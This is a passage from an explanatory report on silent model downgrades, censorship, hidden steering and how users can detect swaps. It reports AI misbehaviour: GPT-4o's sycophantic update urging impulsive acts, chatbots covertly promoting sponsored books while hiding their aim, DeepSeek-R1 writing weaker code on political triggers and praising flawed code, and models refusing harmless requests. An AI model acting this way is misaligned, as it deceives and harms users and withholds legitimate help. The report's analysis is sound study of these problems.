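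The third change added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool uses to 25 words and also shortened final answers. Tests before release missed the 3% drop. The effect is real, but the measurement is limited because the drop appeared on only one of several evaluations.

None of this affected the API, so someone who tested the same models there in March would have found them working normally and might have concluded that Claude Code's users were imagining things. Willison wrote that the complaints of the previous two months had a real basis, though the models themselves were not the cause.

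One user, Stella Laurenzo, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She reported that the assistant had moved from studying the code first to editing it first, with less reasoning beforehand. According to InfoQ, the postmortem does not verify all her claims, though the symptoms match closely. Her records came from real work, where the tasks also change from month to month, so they were better suited to showing that something had changed than to finding out why.

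### ChatGPT's router and the mini-model reports

OpenAI's router for GPT-5 failed on its first day. On 8 August 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). He announced changes to how requests are divided between the quick model and the reasoning model, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Users who thought the new model was weak that day were right about the service, and they learned the cause within a day. Altman did not say how many requests were affected.

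The fault added to a broader grievance, as OpenAI had withdrawn older models at the same time. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints about broken working routines and distrust of the "invisible model picker". The Decoder reported that some users suspected the router was meant to send costly requests to cheaper models. At launch, OpenAI had also sharply cut the number of reasoning requests paying customers could make. It later raised the limit to 3,000 messages a week, after which a smaller reasoning model took over, and let users choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes. These changes made the router less of a constraint but did not explain why it had sent a particular request to one model rather than another.

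In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of its free service and of Go, a cheap subscription, to a reasoning model for hard questions. By default, GPT-5.2 Instant now answered those questions. It was the company's cheapest model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI disclosed the change in its release notes, but a free user who had not read them would have had little reason to know that a stronger model might have answered their hard questions before the change.

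The reports from summer 2026 are more serious because they concern whether the model name shown to users was accurate. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, subscribers wrote that they had selected GPT-5.6 Pro and received very quick, poor answers. Some of them saved the traffic between their browser and OpenAI's servers, which listed the requested model as gpt-5-6-pro and the "resolved" model as gpt-5-5-mini. They had seen no notice of a limit or a fallback. One user added in August that the label on messages apparently written by the mini model still read "5.6 Sol used", Sol being the version of GPT-5.6 they had selected.

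Other threads contain similar accounts. A user in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* gave the exact time of one such request, on 23 August 2026, and reported that the right model had returned by the evening of 26 August, Shanghai time. *ChatGPT is silently downgrading to mini models* reports the same mismatch on Plus, a cheaper plan. Earlier in the year, a translator noticed that the tone had changed from one day to the next, then found that their exported data listed GPT-5.4 as the resolved model although they had chosen GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*).

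These logs are better evidence than an impression that answers have got worse. The entry came from OpenAI's servers, and people with different plans and devices, in different countries, reported the same one. But they chose to post in threads that attracted anyone with the same problem, so their number doesn't show how common it was. OpenAI has not explained in the threads what the entry means. Other evidence offered there is weaker. One subscriber put the same difficult question to five settings and ranked the answers without knowing which was which. Pro came last, below even the instant setting. The test used only one question and one judge, and the subscriber conceded that the test could not identify the model. Another user reported an answer that named GPT-5.5 mini as its source, but models' descriptions of what they are are often wrong.

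A closing post in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, apparently by OpenAI staff, said the company may temporarily limit access to certain models "based on account activity", even for paying subscribers. The post did not describe the checks. It added that the team had improved "this behaviour", but that the behaviour would not stop completely. A later version of OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists repeated failed logins and access from unknown locations among the things that "may prompt a temporary downgrade", and says users may receive a notification.

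This explanation fits many of the reports. One subscriber spent $500 on several accounts without getting the Pro model to work reliably, then logged into a friend's account on the same device and used it for five days without trouble. Another received the mini model for four days before a banner warned of suspicious activity. But that user then opened a new account from a fresh home connection and again got instant answers full of errors, this time without a banner. A fault in the checks may have caused some of the restrictions, since a forum reply mentioned a fix that had helped some users.

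OpenAI has acknowledged that it restricts accounts and that a restriction can mean a weaker model. It has not confirmed whether GPT-5.5 mini wrote the answers in question, whether the screen displayed the wrong model name, how many people were affected, or whether the downgraded answers counted against the allowance for the better model. Users report that support staff acknowledged the mismatch in their logs, but OpenAI has not done so publicly. The claim in the threads that the company was diverting computing power to new models is speculation. A company trying to stop account sharing may not want to tell suspected users what triggered its checks. That would explain the silence without any wish to save computing power, but it would not help customers who were wrongly flagged.

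### Updates, and the difference between change and decline

An update can make a service better on average but worse for a particular person. The word limits in Claude Code and the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna both improved the style of answers but made them less accurate. Providers may also send requests for an old version to its successor. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a paying customer complained that a dated version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model had become less detailed and less correct, and that its answers now resembled those of the current version. A reply confirmed that Google had redirected the old version to the new one, so the customer had correctly detected the switch. The thread contains only users' opinions on whether the newer model was worse in general.

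In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They reported that GPT-4 had become far worse at recognising prime numbers and at writing code that ran without edits, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had weakened the model.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the tests had measured changes in the models' behavior rather than their ability. In the first version of the study, every number in the prime test was prime. The March model tended to answer that a number was prime and the June model that it was not, so the March model scored well even though it was no better at telling primes from other numbers. In the coding test, the June model had started to put formatting marks around its programs. The test ran the whole answer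 as code, including the marks, and counted the resulting error as a failure.

Critics are right that Chen and his colleagues did not show a loss of ability. But a company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would still have seen its product break in June, because the format of the answers had changed. The study showed that a model could change a great deal within three months under the same name. A test for lost ability must include cases where the model's old habit gives the wrong answer, and must not count a harmless change of format as a failure.

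### Resellers

Some customers buy access to a model from a reseller instead of the company that built it, often because the official service is expensive or unavailable in their country. Researchers call the service a shadow API when the reseller is unofficial and claims to pass requests on to a well-known model and return its answers. Under this report's definition, the reseller is the provider. It can do everything an official provider can, and it usually has less reputation to lose.

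A reseller also has a more direct incentive to substitute a weaker model. If it pays the official price for every request and charges customers less, it loses money unless it has a discount or an irregular source of access. Sending part of the traffic to a cheap model with freely available weights eliminates that loss at once, and customers still see the expensive model's name.

*Real money, fake models*, an audit of services that resell access to AI models, compared several of them with the official versions of the models they claimed to sell. It found differences in performance and signs that some answers came from other models. This is evidence of deception among resellers, not among the companies that train and sell their own models. Anyone who judges a model through a reseller, including researchers who use one to save money, may blame the model's maker for faults in a system the maker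 never ran.

### Whether providers weaken models on purpose to save money

The suspicion that large providers weaken their services without notice rests mainly on their incentive to do so, which is real. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether an answer is cheap or expensive to produce, and capacity is scarce. When OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT in December 2026, it argued that retiring old models "frees up compute", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026).

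Customers also get angry when they can see a provider cutting back. In November 2026 OpenAI corrected a billing error that had undercounted the use of its new GPT-6.2 models, which meant subscribers would reach their limits up to 40% faster than the week before. Reddit users quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* took this as a sign that the company lacked the computing power to serve even paying customers. The dispute was about the number of answers, which customers can count. A provider that lowered the quality of its answers instead would probably hear fewer complaints, at least for a while.

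Providers have less reason to weaken a service secretly because they can ration computing power openly, and they already do so through usage limits, prices and the retirement of models. Many engineers would have to keep a secret programme quiet, and exposure could cost more than the programme saved. The documented faults are also poor evidence of a scheme to save money. The caching bug in Claude Code made the service process more text, and Anthropic fixed the problem with its approximate method by switching to one that cost slightly more to run.

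Denials of degradation have some value, but they cover less than they seem to. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote "We never intentionally degrade our models" in a post that also said it had lowered Claude Code's default effort knowing that results would be slightly weaker. Both statements can be true if the promise covers the model but not the settings of the product around it, a distinction that matters little to a programmer who gets a worse answer. Later that year, the company deliberately limited some of Claude Fable 5's help with AI research, so the April statement was not a reliable guide to its later policy.

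No public evidence in these cases shows a large provider secretly lowering a model's quality to cut costs. The evidence does support the milder charge that providers choose cheaper or faster settings knowing that some answers will be worse, and often disclose this somewhere other than beside the answer. OpenAI also gives some paying customers a weaker model for reasons it will not explain in detail. The lack of a proven case of secret cost-cutting should reassure users only a little, because outsiders have poor means of detecting it. If a secret scheme had a one-in-five chance of being exposed, the absence of any exposure would reduce the odds that it had happened by only a fifth.

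## How answers are filtered or steered without notice

A provider can make an AI system withhold some things or favour others without reducing its abilities. It can do this through training, the system prompt or the output filter. Training changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model and runs it elsewhere also gets the behaviour, while a provider can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Another method is to add a quantity called a steering vector to the model's internal activations, which pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction. Anthropic used one to limit Claude Fable 5's help with AI research.

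### From refusal to omission

The table lists the main forms of shaping, starting with the one that leaves the clearest trace in the answer.

| Form | Where a provider can apply it | What a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | Training, system prompt or output filter | An apology or a message that the service can't help |
| Partial answer | Training, system prompt or output filter | A short or vague reply, or one that stops midway |
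| Promoted product or view | Training or system prompt | One option that gets more praise or more space than the rest |
| Slanted wording | Training or system prompt | One-sided language, if the reader knows another way to put it |
| Omission | Training, system prompt or output filter | Nothing, unless the reader knows what is missing |

Users know to look elsewhere after a refusal, and a suspicious reader can examine the wording of a promotional or slanted answer, but an omission leaves no words to examine. Suppose a patient asks about treatments for a bad knee, and the answer describes four of the five that doctors use. Every sentence may be true, so checking the facts one by one turns up no error. The patient could notice the gap only by already knowing about the fifth treatment.

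Any answer leaves out most of what someone could write about its subject. Even a reader who notices that an answer omits a treatment, for example, can't tell whether the provider ordered the omission, the model lacked information about the treatment, or the answer was kept short.

### Political filtering in Chinese models

Chinese law requires generative AI services to do some filtering. Rules that took effect in August 2023 forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, and require services to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

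In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that the government had censored on social media. With few exceptions, they asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused 0% to 2.8%.

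The Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers, even excluding refusals. About 22% of the time, DeepSeek gave an answer that failed to convey even the basic facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models in this part of the study. The rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American range. BaiChuan refused far more often than DeepSeek but gave fewer such answers, so its users had a better chance of knowing that it was withholding something.

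The failed answers took three forms. A model asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng disputed the premise, replying that no official information in China identified him as one. A model asked about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A quick search would show that the claim about Liu is false, but the answer about internet censorship is harder to catch because a reader who looked up its claims would find that the government does describe its policy in those words.

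The study probably misses many omissions. It did not count an answer about the journalist Gao Yu as a failure if the answer gave her profession and mentioned her arrest, even if it left out the reason. Small differences between models in these rates also mean little, because the automatic scoring agreed with human judgments only 83% of the time.

Pan and Xu considered other explanations for the gap. One is that Chinese text on these subjects is scarce or already censored, in which case the same model should do much better in English. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models refused far less often. ChatGLM, which came out before the rules took effect, refused least of the four, though its academic origins could also explain that.

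Deliberate filtering is the best explanation for refusals that cluster on sensitive subjects, though the researchers stress that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the refusals. The wrong answers are weaker evidence of filtering, since a model that has learned little about Liu Xiaobo may also invent something.

Censorship can also reach a model through its training data, without any decision by its developer. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a program that distinguished sanitised Chinese text from other text with 91% accuracy. The paper used this program as part of its tests and found evidence of censorship bias in every model it examined. Fortune (2026) reports research suggesting that China's information controls may affect models built elsewhere, though the research doesn't show that Beijing deliberately manipulated any American company's model.

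A blocked web page returns an error, but a chatbot nearly always replies with something, which Pan and Xu argue makes suppression harder to recognise. Users who want basic facts lose the most and are least able to notice the suppression, whereas those who already know the politics may ask a sensitive question just to test the system. DeepSeek refused to give the researchers travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. A tourist who got the same refusal would probably have blamed a technical fault.

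### Political words and insecure code

Shaping a model's behaviour on one subject may also reduce its ability on another. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download. CrowdStrike, an American security company, used the model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results. It chose 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography, then added irrelevant details about who the code was for to the system prompt. It tried each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests.

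Without the added phrases, 19% of the programs were vulnerable to attack. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points. Each version of the prompt produced at most 250 programs, so chance could move its result by about five points in either direction. This was also the most striking of 121 results, so it likely overstates the effect. But the pattern doesn't depend on one result, because CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs or Tibet. Another language model scored the programs, and it was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 that a person had also scored.

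The model's description of its work could be confident even when the code was bad. In one example, it wrote a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet. The program contained secret values that should have been stored separately and was not valid code, but the model's output described it as following "PayPal's best practices". In another, the model built a website for Uyghurs with a working sign-up form and an administration page that anyone could open without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the exercise and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club also had flaws, but much less serious ones.

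DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike could read the model's reasoning, which often contained a detailed plan for the program just before the refusal. Because CrowdStrike had used no outside filter, it concluded that this behaviour came from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training in political values may have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this association then affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the people affected would have little chance of noticing, because the difference appears only as an average over many programs. A Uyghur organisation would see the flaws in its own website but would not have one the model built for a football club to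 compare it with.

### The edits to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a new instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Fortune, 2025). They could find it because xAI let users read the prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone. He called the change "obviously not in line with our values", and the company reversed it (The Decoder, 2025).

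The instruction did not fully work even while it was in force. In one conversation described by Euronews (2025), Grok still called Musk "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X, his social network, and revealed the instruction to ignore such sources. Users who did not ask about Grok's instructions would have had no reason to suspect that it was leaving sources out.

Euronews confirmed that xAI had removed the instruction and found that Grok now named Musk without hedging. But tests in April found that Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have adjusted the model in some other way. The tests don't establish this, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently at different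 times. Publishing a system prompt would not reveal a change to the model's weights. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about such controls too.

The next edit was much easier to notice because, for several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a picture of a dog, and another about a baseball player's statistics. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company restored the old prompt, promised to publish all its system prompts, and announced stricter reviews and 24-hour monitoring.

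People caught this edit quickly because Grok raised the claim in answers that had nothing to do with South Africa. If Grok had raised it only in answers about South Africa, fewer people would have seen it, and they would have had less reason to suspect an instruction. Outsiders also can't verify that the February and May edits were unauthorised. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that xAI changed the prompt again in July, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

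### A flattering update that passed its tests

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. This behaviour came from training, and OpenAI did not intend it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of users' feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training teaches the model to raise. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

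The update passed OpenAI's tests because none of them measured flattery. Standard evaluations of mathematics, coding and general chat mostly gave good results. OpenAI then let a small number of users try the new model and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like it, but they were the people being flattered, so their approval couldn't show whether flattery was a problem. The Transmitter reports that participants in the *Science* study of flattering models, published in March 2026, often described such models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

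Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the test results and user ratings were good, and later called this the wrong decision. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and recognised by Sunday that the model was too flattering. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the old model on Monday. By then the flattery was a big story, and Willison (2025) wrote that several journalists had contacted him about it. A milder version might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

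After the reversal, OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. It fell short of the last promise with the October 2026 update to GPT-6 Luna, whose release notes left out the loss of accuracy.

### Whether people notice promotion and slant

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from an online catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot based on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

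The detection score in the table measures how many of the books that participants identified as promoted really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
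| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

When the chatbot promoted sponsored books without labeling them, 22.3% of participants reported noticing any bias, and 14.6% did when it also tried to hide its aim. Most of the books that participants who noticed bias named as promoted were sponsored, so the main difficulty was suspecting bias at all.

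Participants chose sponsored books less often with the warning and labels, by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference could be due to chance. Given the size of the groups, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one, so it doesn't show that labels are useless. The researchers also tested the labelled chatbot two weeks or more after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison less secure than one within a single experiment.

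The chatbots praised the sponsored books, but they also attached warnings to the others or described them in a few flat words. Salvi and colleagues call this treatment of the other books "selective neglect". The extent to which a chatbot used either tactic was a better predictor of the choice of a sponsored book than any form of praise. This is a correlation, since the tactics in each conversation were left to the model, but it suggests that leaving things out is an important part of promotion.

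Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. After the researchers told them about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot had promoted books. The drop in the search group was small enough to be due to chance. Most people who had wanted the book still kept it. But a bad novel does a reader little harm, and people may be more suspicious of advice about a loan or a medicine.

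In an earlier experiment with older models and more varied conversations, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones. One participant asked for help with a cover letter and received one that praised Canva, a design tool. About half of those who were shown a label did not notice it. Between 67% and 88% of people in each group that received advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising, and some mistook advertising links for sources. With GPT-4o, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the one without any. The groups were small, so these ratings are less reliable than the finding that many people missed the advertising. When the researchers revealed the advertising, participants found it manipulative and intrusive.

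Political slant can be just as hard to notice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two groups had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, set to favour social media for one group and oppose it for the other. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. Only 10% of people who agreed with their assistant's view noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, while 30% of those who disagreed did. The last two figures are approximate because the researchers asked people about their original opinion only after the assistant might have changed it.

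A larger follow-up with 2,582 people, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In two experiments, people's views again moved towards the assistant's, and most participants were unaware of the bias or its influence. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale, that it occurred even in people who did not accept the suggested text, and that warnings about possible bias made little difference.

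In the 2023 experiment, people were three times as likely to notice a slant against their own opinion as one that agreed with it. A chatbot that slanted its answers towards each user's existing views would therefore be especially hard to catch, and a flattering model does something similar. None of these experiments tested answers that only left something out, but people would presumably notice omissions even less often.

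### What makes shaping illegitimate

Every provider shapes its models, since it has to decide how a chatbot should answer a question about abortion and whether it should help a stranger grow a dangerous virus. Few critics want providers to remove every filter, because some filters prevent serious harm. Providers also can't avoid these decisions by promising neutrality. Fortune notes that Anthropic has promoted Claude as politically "even-handed", citing a score of 94% on the company's own evaluation, but a company that writes such a test also decides what counts as even-handed.

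One objection is to concealment. Babuschkin defended xAI's handling of the February edit partly on the grounds that, as Windows Central quotes him, "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok". Users did catch the instruction because they could read the prompt. But a provider has good reason to keep some details of a safety filter secret, because a person who wants help with a weapon could use them. That reason rarely justifies hiding the fact that a filter has changed an answer, since the provider can tell users that it has withheld something without explaining exactly what triggered the decision. Even such a notice might give too much away on a few dangerous subjects, but not on political history or book recommendations.

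Critics also object to shaping that serves someone other than the user, even when it is visible. People could read Grok's February instruction, but it still protected Musk, the company's owner, and his political ally. VentureBeat asked whether the edit had put Musk's image ahead of public safety and transparency. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, compares this kind of influence with China's. The comparison is useful but limited, because DeepSeek operates under a law that also binds its Chinese competitors, whereas xAI faced public criticism and withdrew its edits in February and May. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* also notes that Grok often contradicted Musk, including on immigration, so his influence over its opinions was far from complete.

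Users' interests are not always easy to identify. Refusing to help with a weapon goes against what the person asking wants but protects other people. The flattering version of GPT-4o pleased the users who tested it, though it could reinforce their worst impulses. Users' approval is therefore a poor test of whether shaping an AI system's answers is legitimate, just as it was a poor guide in arguments over what Facebook's feed should show people.

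Concealment is the more serious fault in practice, because users can't object to an interest they don't know about. A shopper who knows that a chatbot earns money from certain books can at least trust its advice less, although more than half of the participants who received a warning in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues still chose a sponsored book.

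## What a single user can notice

A user who suspects a silent change can read the label on an answer, time the response, ask the chatbot what is wrong, or keep some test questions. Most of these checks help identify the model but show little about how well it is working. The better ones need a record from before the change, which few people have.

### Labels and notices

A notice that a weaker model has taken over is strong evidence of a switch, since a provider has little to gain from showing one falsely. The lack of a notice is much weaker evidence that no switch happened. Subscribers who reported downgrades from GPT-5.6 Pro in the summer of 2026 had seen no notice, and one of them still saw the stronger model's name on the messages.

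An outside check found that most model labels were accurate on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests for a model to one of several companies that host it. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested 96 hosted versions of 13 models with freely available weights, and 92 gave answers that matched the model on the label. One host was serving Google's Gemma 4 under the name of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Another mismatch probably came from a host that had turned the model's reasoning off, and the other two remain unexplained.

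Even a correctly labeled model can behave differently from one host to another. Of the 15 hosted versions of DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 reasoned before almost every answer, three never did, and one did so 38% of the time. A customer who switched hosts could have lost accuracy on hard questions while the model's name stayed the same.

### Speed and token counts

Users can't infer a cause from response time because too many things affect it. A quick answer may come from a smaller model, a lower effort setting or a lightly loaded server. The programmer whose GPT-5.3-Codex requests went to GPT-5.2 noticed slower responses, while the subscribers who reported downgrades from GPT-5.6 Pro noticed faster ones. A change in speed that lasts for days is a reason to look further, but it doesn't show that the answers are worse.

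Users may even prefer the quicker answers. Scale AI, which ranks models by its users' votes, found that people ranked GPT-5 higher at low effort than at medium, and higher at medium than at high. In a 15-person pilot study for *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (2026), a smaller model could seem at least as intelligent as a larger one when it replied faster or more sociably. Scale AI's result is the better evidence, because the pilot was tiny and compared two old models of different kinds.

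People who use a model through an API can also see how many tokens each request contained. If they are billed for more input tokens than they sent, someone has added text. Parikh's question "What is today's date?" was counted as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7, and the surplus was the same on every message. Parikh could not see what the extra text contained or whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it. With one host of Kimi K2.5, a surplus of 19 tokens shrank to one when Parikh sent his own system prompt, which suggests that the host had been adding a default prompt.

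A high input token count can mean that hidden text was added to the prompt, but it doesn't prove that the model was swapped. Nineteen of the hosted versions used more input tokens than others of the same model, and 15 of those were still the advertised model. A normal count doesn't rule out hidden text either, because GPT-5 and four other models gave the correct date even though the bill showed only the question's tokens.

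### Asking the model about itself

Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked 25 models "What model are you?" ten times each through their APIs. Only 8% of the 250 answers gave the exact model. Another 56% were correct but incomplete, often giving just the maker or the model family, and 36% were wrong. Getting the same answer every time doesn't show that it is correct, since Claude Sonnet 5 called itself GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash called itself gpt-4o-mini in all ten of their answers.

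A model cannot inspect the computer it runs on. If a user asks which model it is, it can repeat a name from its training text, which contains a lot about other chatbots, or from the system prompt, in which case the user may learn nothing beyond the label on the screen.

Figures from Yan and colleagues, averaged over 25 models, suggest that a wrong name is weak evidence of a swap. A model that nobody had swapped would still give a name that contradicts the label 36% of the time. Even if a swapped model always did so, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.36, or about 2.8, and a user who had put the chance of a swap at 2% should raise it to only about 5%. A wrong name would be stronger evidence from Gemini-3.7-Flash, which identified itself correctly every time, while "GPT-5" from Claude Sonnet 5 would be no evidence of a swap.

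Users do treat a wrong name as proof of a downgrade. In *[Bug] Paying $250/month for Ultra*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a subscriber selected Claude Opus 4.6, saw the model call itself Claude Sonnet, and complained of a secret downgrade. Another user replied that the models may not know their own versions, and that the menu might be wrong too. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves, and concluded from differences in their writing that they were not copies of the models they claimed to be. In its survey of 208 people, misidentification damaged trust more than a logical error did.

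Newer models may be harder to confuse about their identity. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid questions about identity inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. It fell from 61% to 11% between two versions of Kimi and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. These questions were designed to mislead, but Yan and colleagues got wrong answers from even newer models by asking plainly.

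A leading question makes the reply even less useful. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked both Claude and non-Claude models which version of Claude they were. The question easily confused the API version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A user who writes "You're the cheap model, aren't you?" supplies the answer in the same way.

A model's admission of a mistake has the same weakness. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) tested models by secretly replacing the word "the" in their answers while they were still writing. When one version of Qwen2.5 was asked how many days there are in a week, the word "rowboat" was inserted into its reply. The model apologised, said it had meant to write "That's all!" and added "My mistake!". A smaller version, whose answer contained "doormat", suggested that the user had made a typing error. Both explanations were false, though the models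 had no way of knowing that.

These two examples come from older models that had not been accused of anything, so they don't show how often chatbots wrongly confirm an accusation. But an accused chatbot is in a similar position. Its input includes the accusation and its own earlier text, but not the router's log or the numerical precision of its weights, unless the provider adds them. A model trained to please may well agree that it has been holding back, but neither its agreement nor a denial would be good evidence of whether it had.

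### Asking a second model

Some users paste a suspicious answer into another company's chatbot and ask it to look for sabotage. This can work when the second model points to something the user can check, as Opus 4.7 did when it found the bug in Claude Code. If the model only gives an opinion on whether the text seems deliberately weakened, the user has nothing to check.

Such verdicts also depend on what the user tells the second model. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rated their own and each other's texts, which were sometimes labeled with the wrong model's name. One score for Claude's text fell from 60% when it was correctly labeled to about 18% when it was labeled "Gemini". The word "sabotage" in a request probably has a similar effect, though the experiment didn't test that.

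A second model is also unreliable at identifying which model wrote an answer. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models had to name the source of short texts. They named a GPT or Claude model 94% of the time for 100-word texts and 97.7% for 500-word texts, although those two families made up only 40% of the actual sources.

Users can check suspicious work more fairly with a second model if they mix in an equal amount of work they know is sound, without labeling which is which. If the model flags sabotage equally often in both, its flags are not evidence of sabotage.

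### One-word questions

Counting a model's answers to trivial questions is a far better way to identify it than asking for its name. Yan and colleagues asked models 20 times each to pick a colour of the rainbow. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red every time, and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue every time.

Parikh turned such habits into a test that a user could run, with questions like "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Parikh first recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then matched a new set of answers to the model most likely to have produced them. Unusual answers provide most of the information. A model that replies "petrichor" where most reply "lavender" tends to do so again. The test identified the exact model 28% of the time with five questions, 55% with ten and 92.5% with 40. A random guess would be right 1.1% of the time.

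Identifying the model is harder in an ordinary chat app, because the provider's system prompt and the user's saved memories both affect the answers. In a smaller test with 14 models, asking 31 questions twice identified the right model 98% of the time with no system prompt, 89% with a generic one and 86% with one that gave the assistant a name and a friendly manner.

To check only whether a service has changed, a user can compare its answers with its earlier ones and needs no profiles of other models. When Parikh retested the 14 models several weeks to three months later, their favourite answers were the same on 89% of questions. About one favourite in ten can therefore change for unimportant reasons, but a change in half of them would be strong evidence that the model or its instructions had changed, though it would not show that the service had become worse. The favourites could also stay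 the same despite a lower effort setting, a dropped message or a fault that affects one request in twenty.

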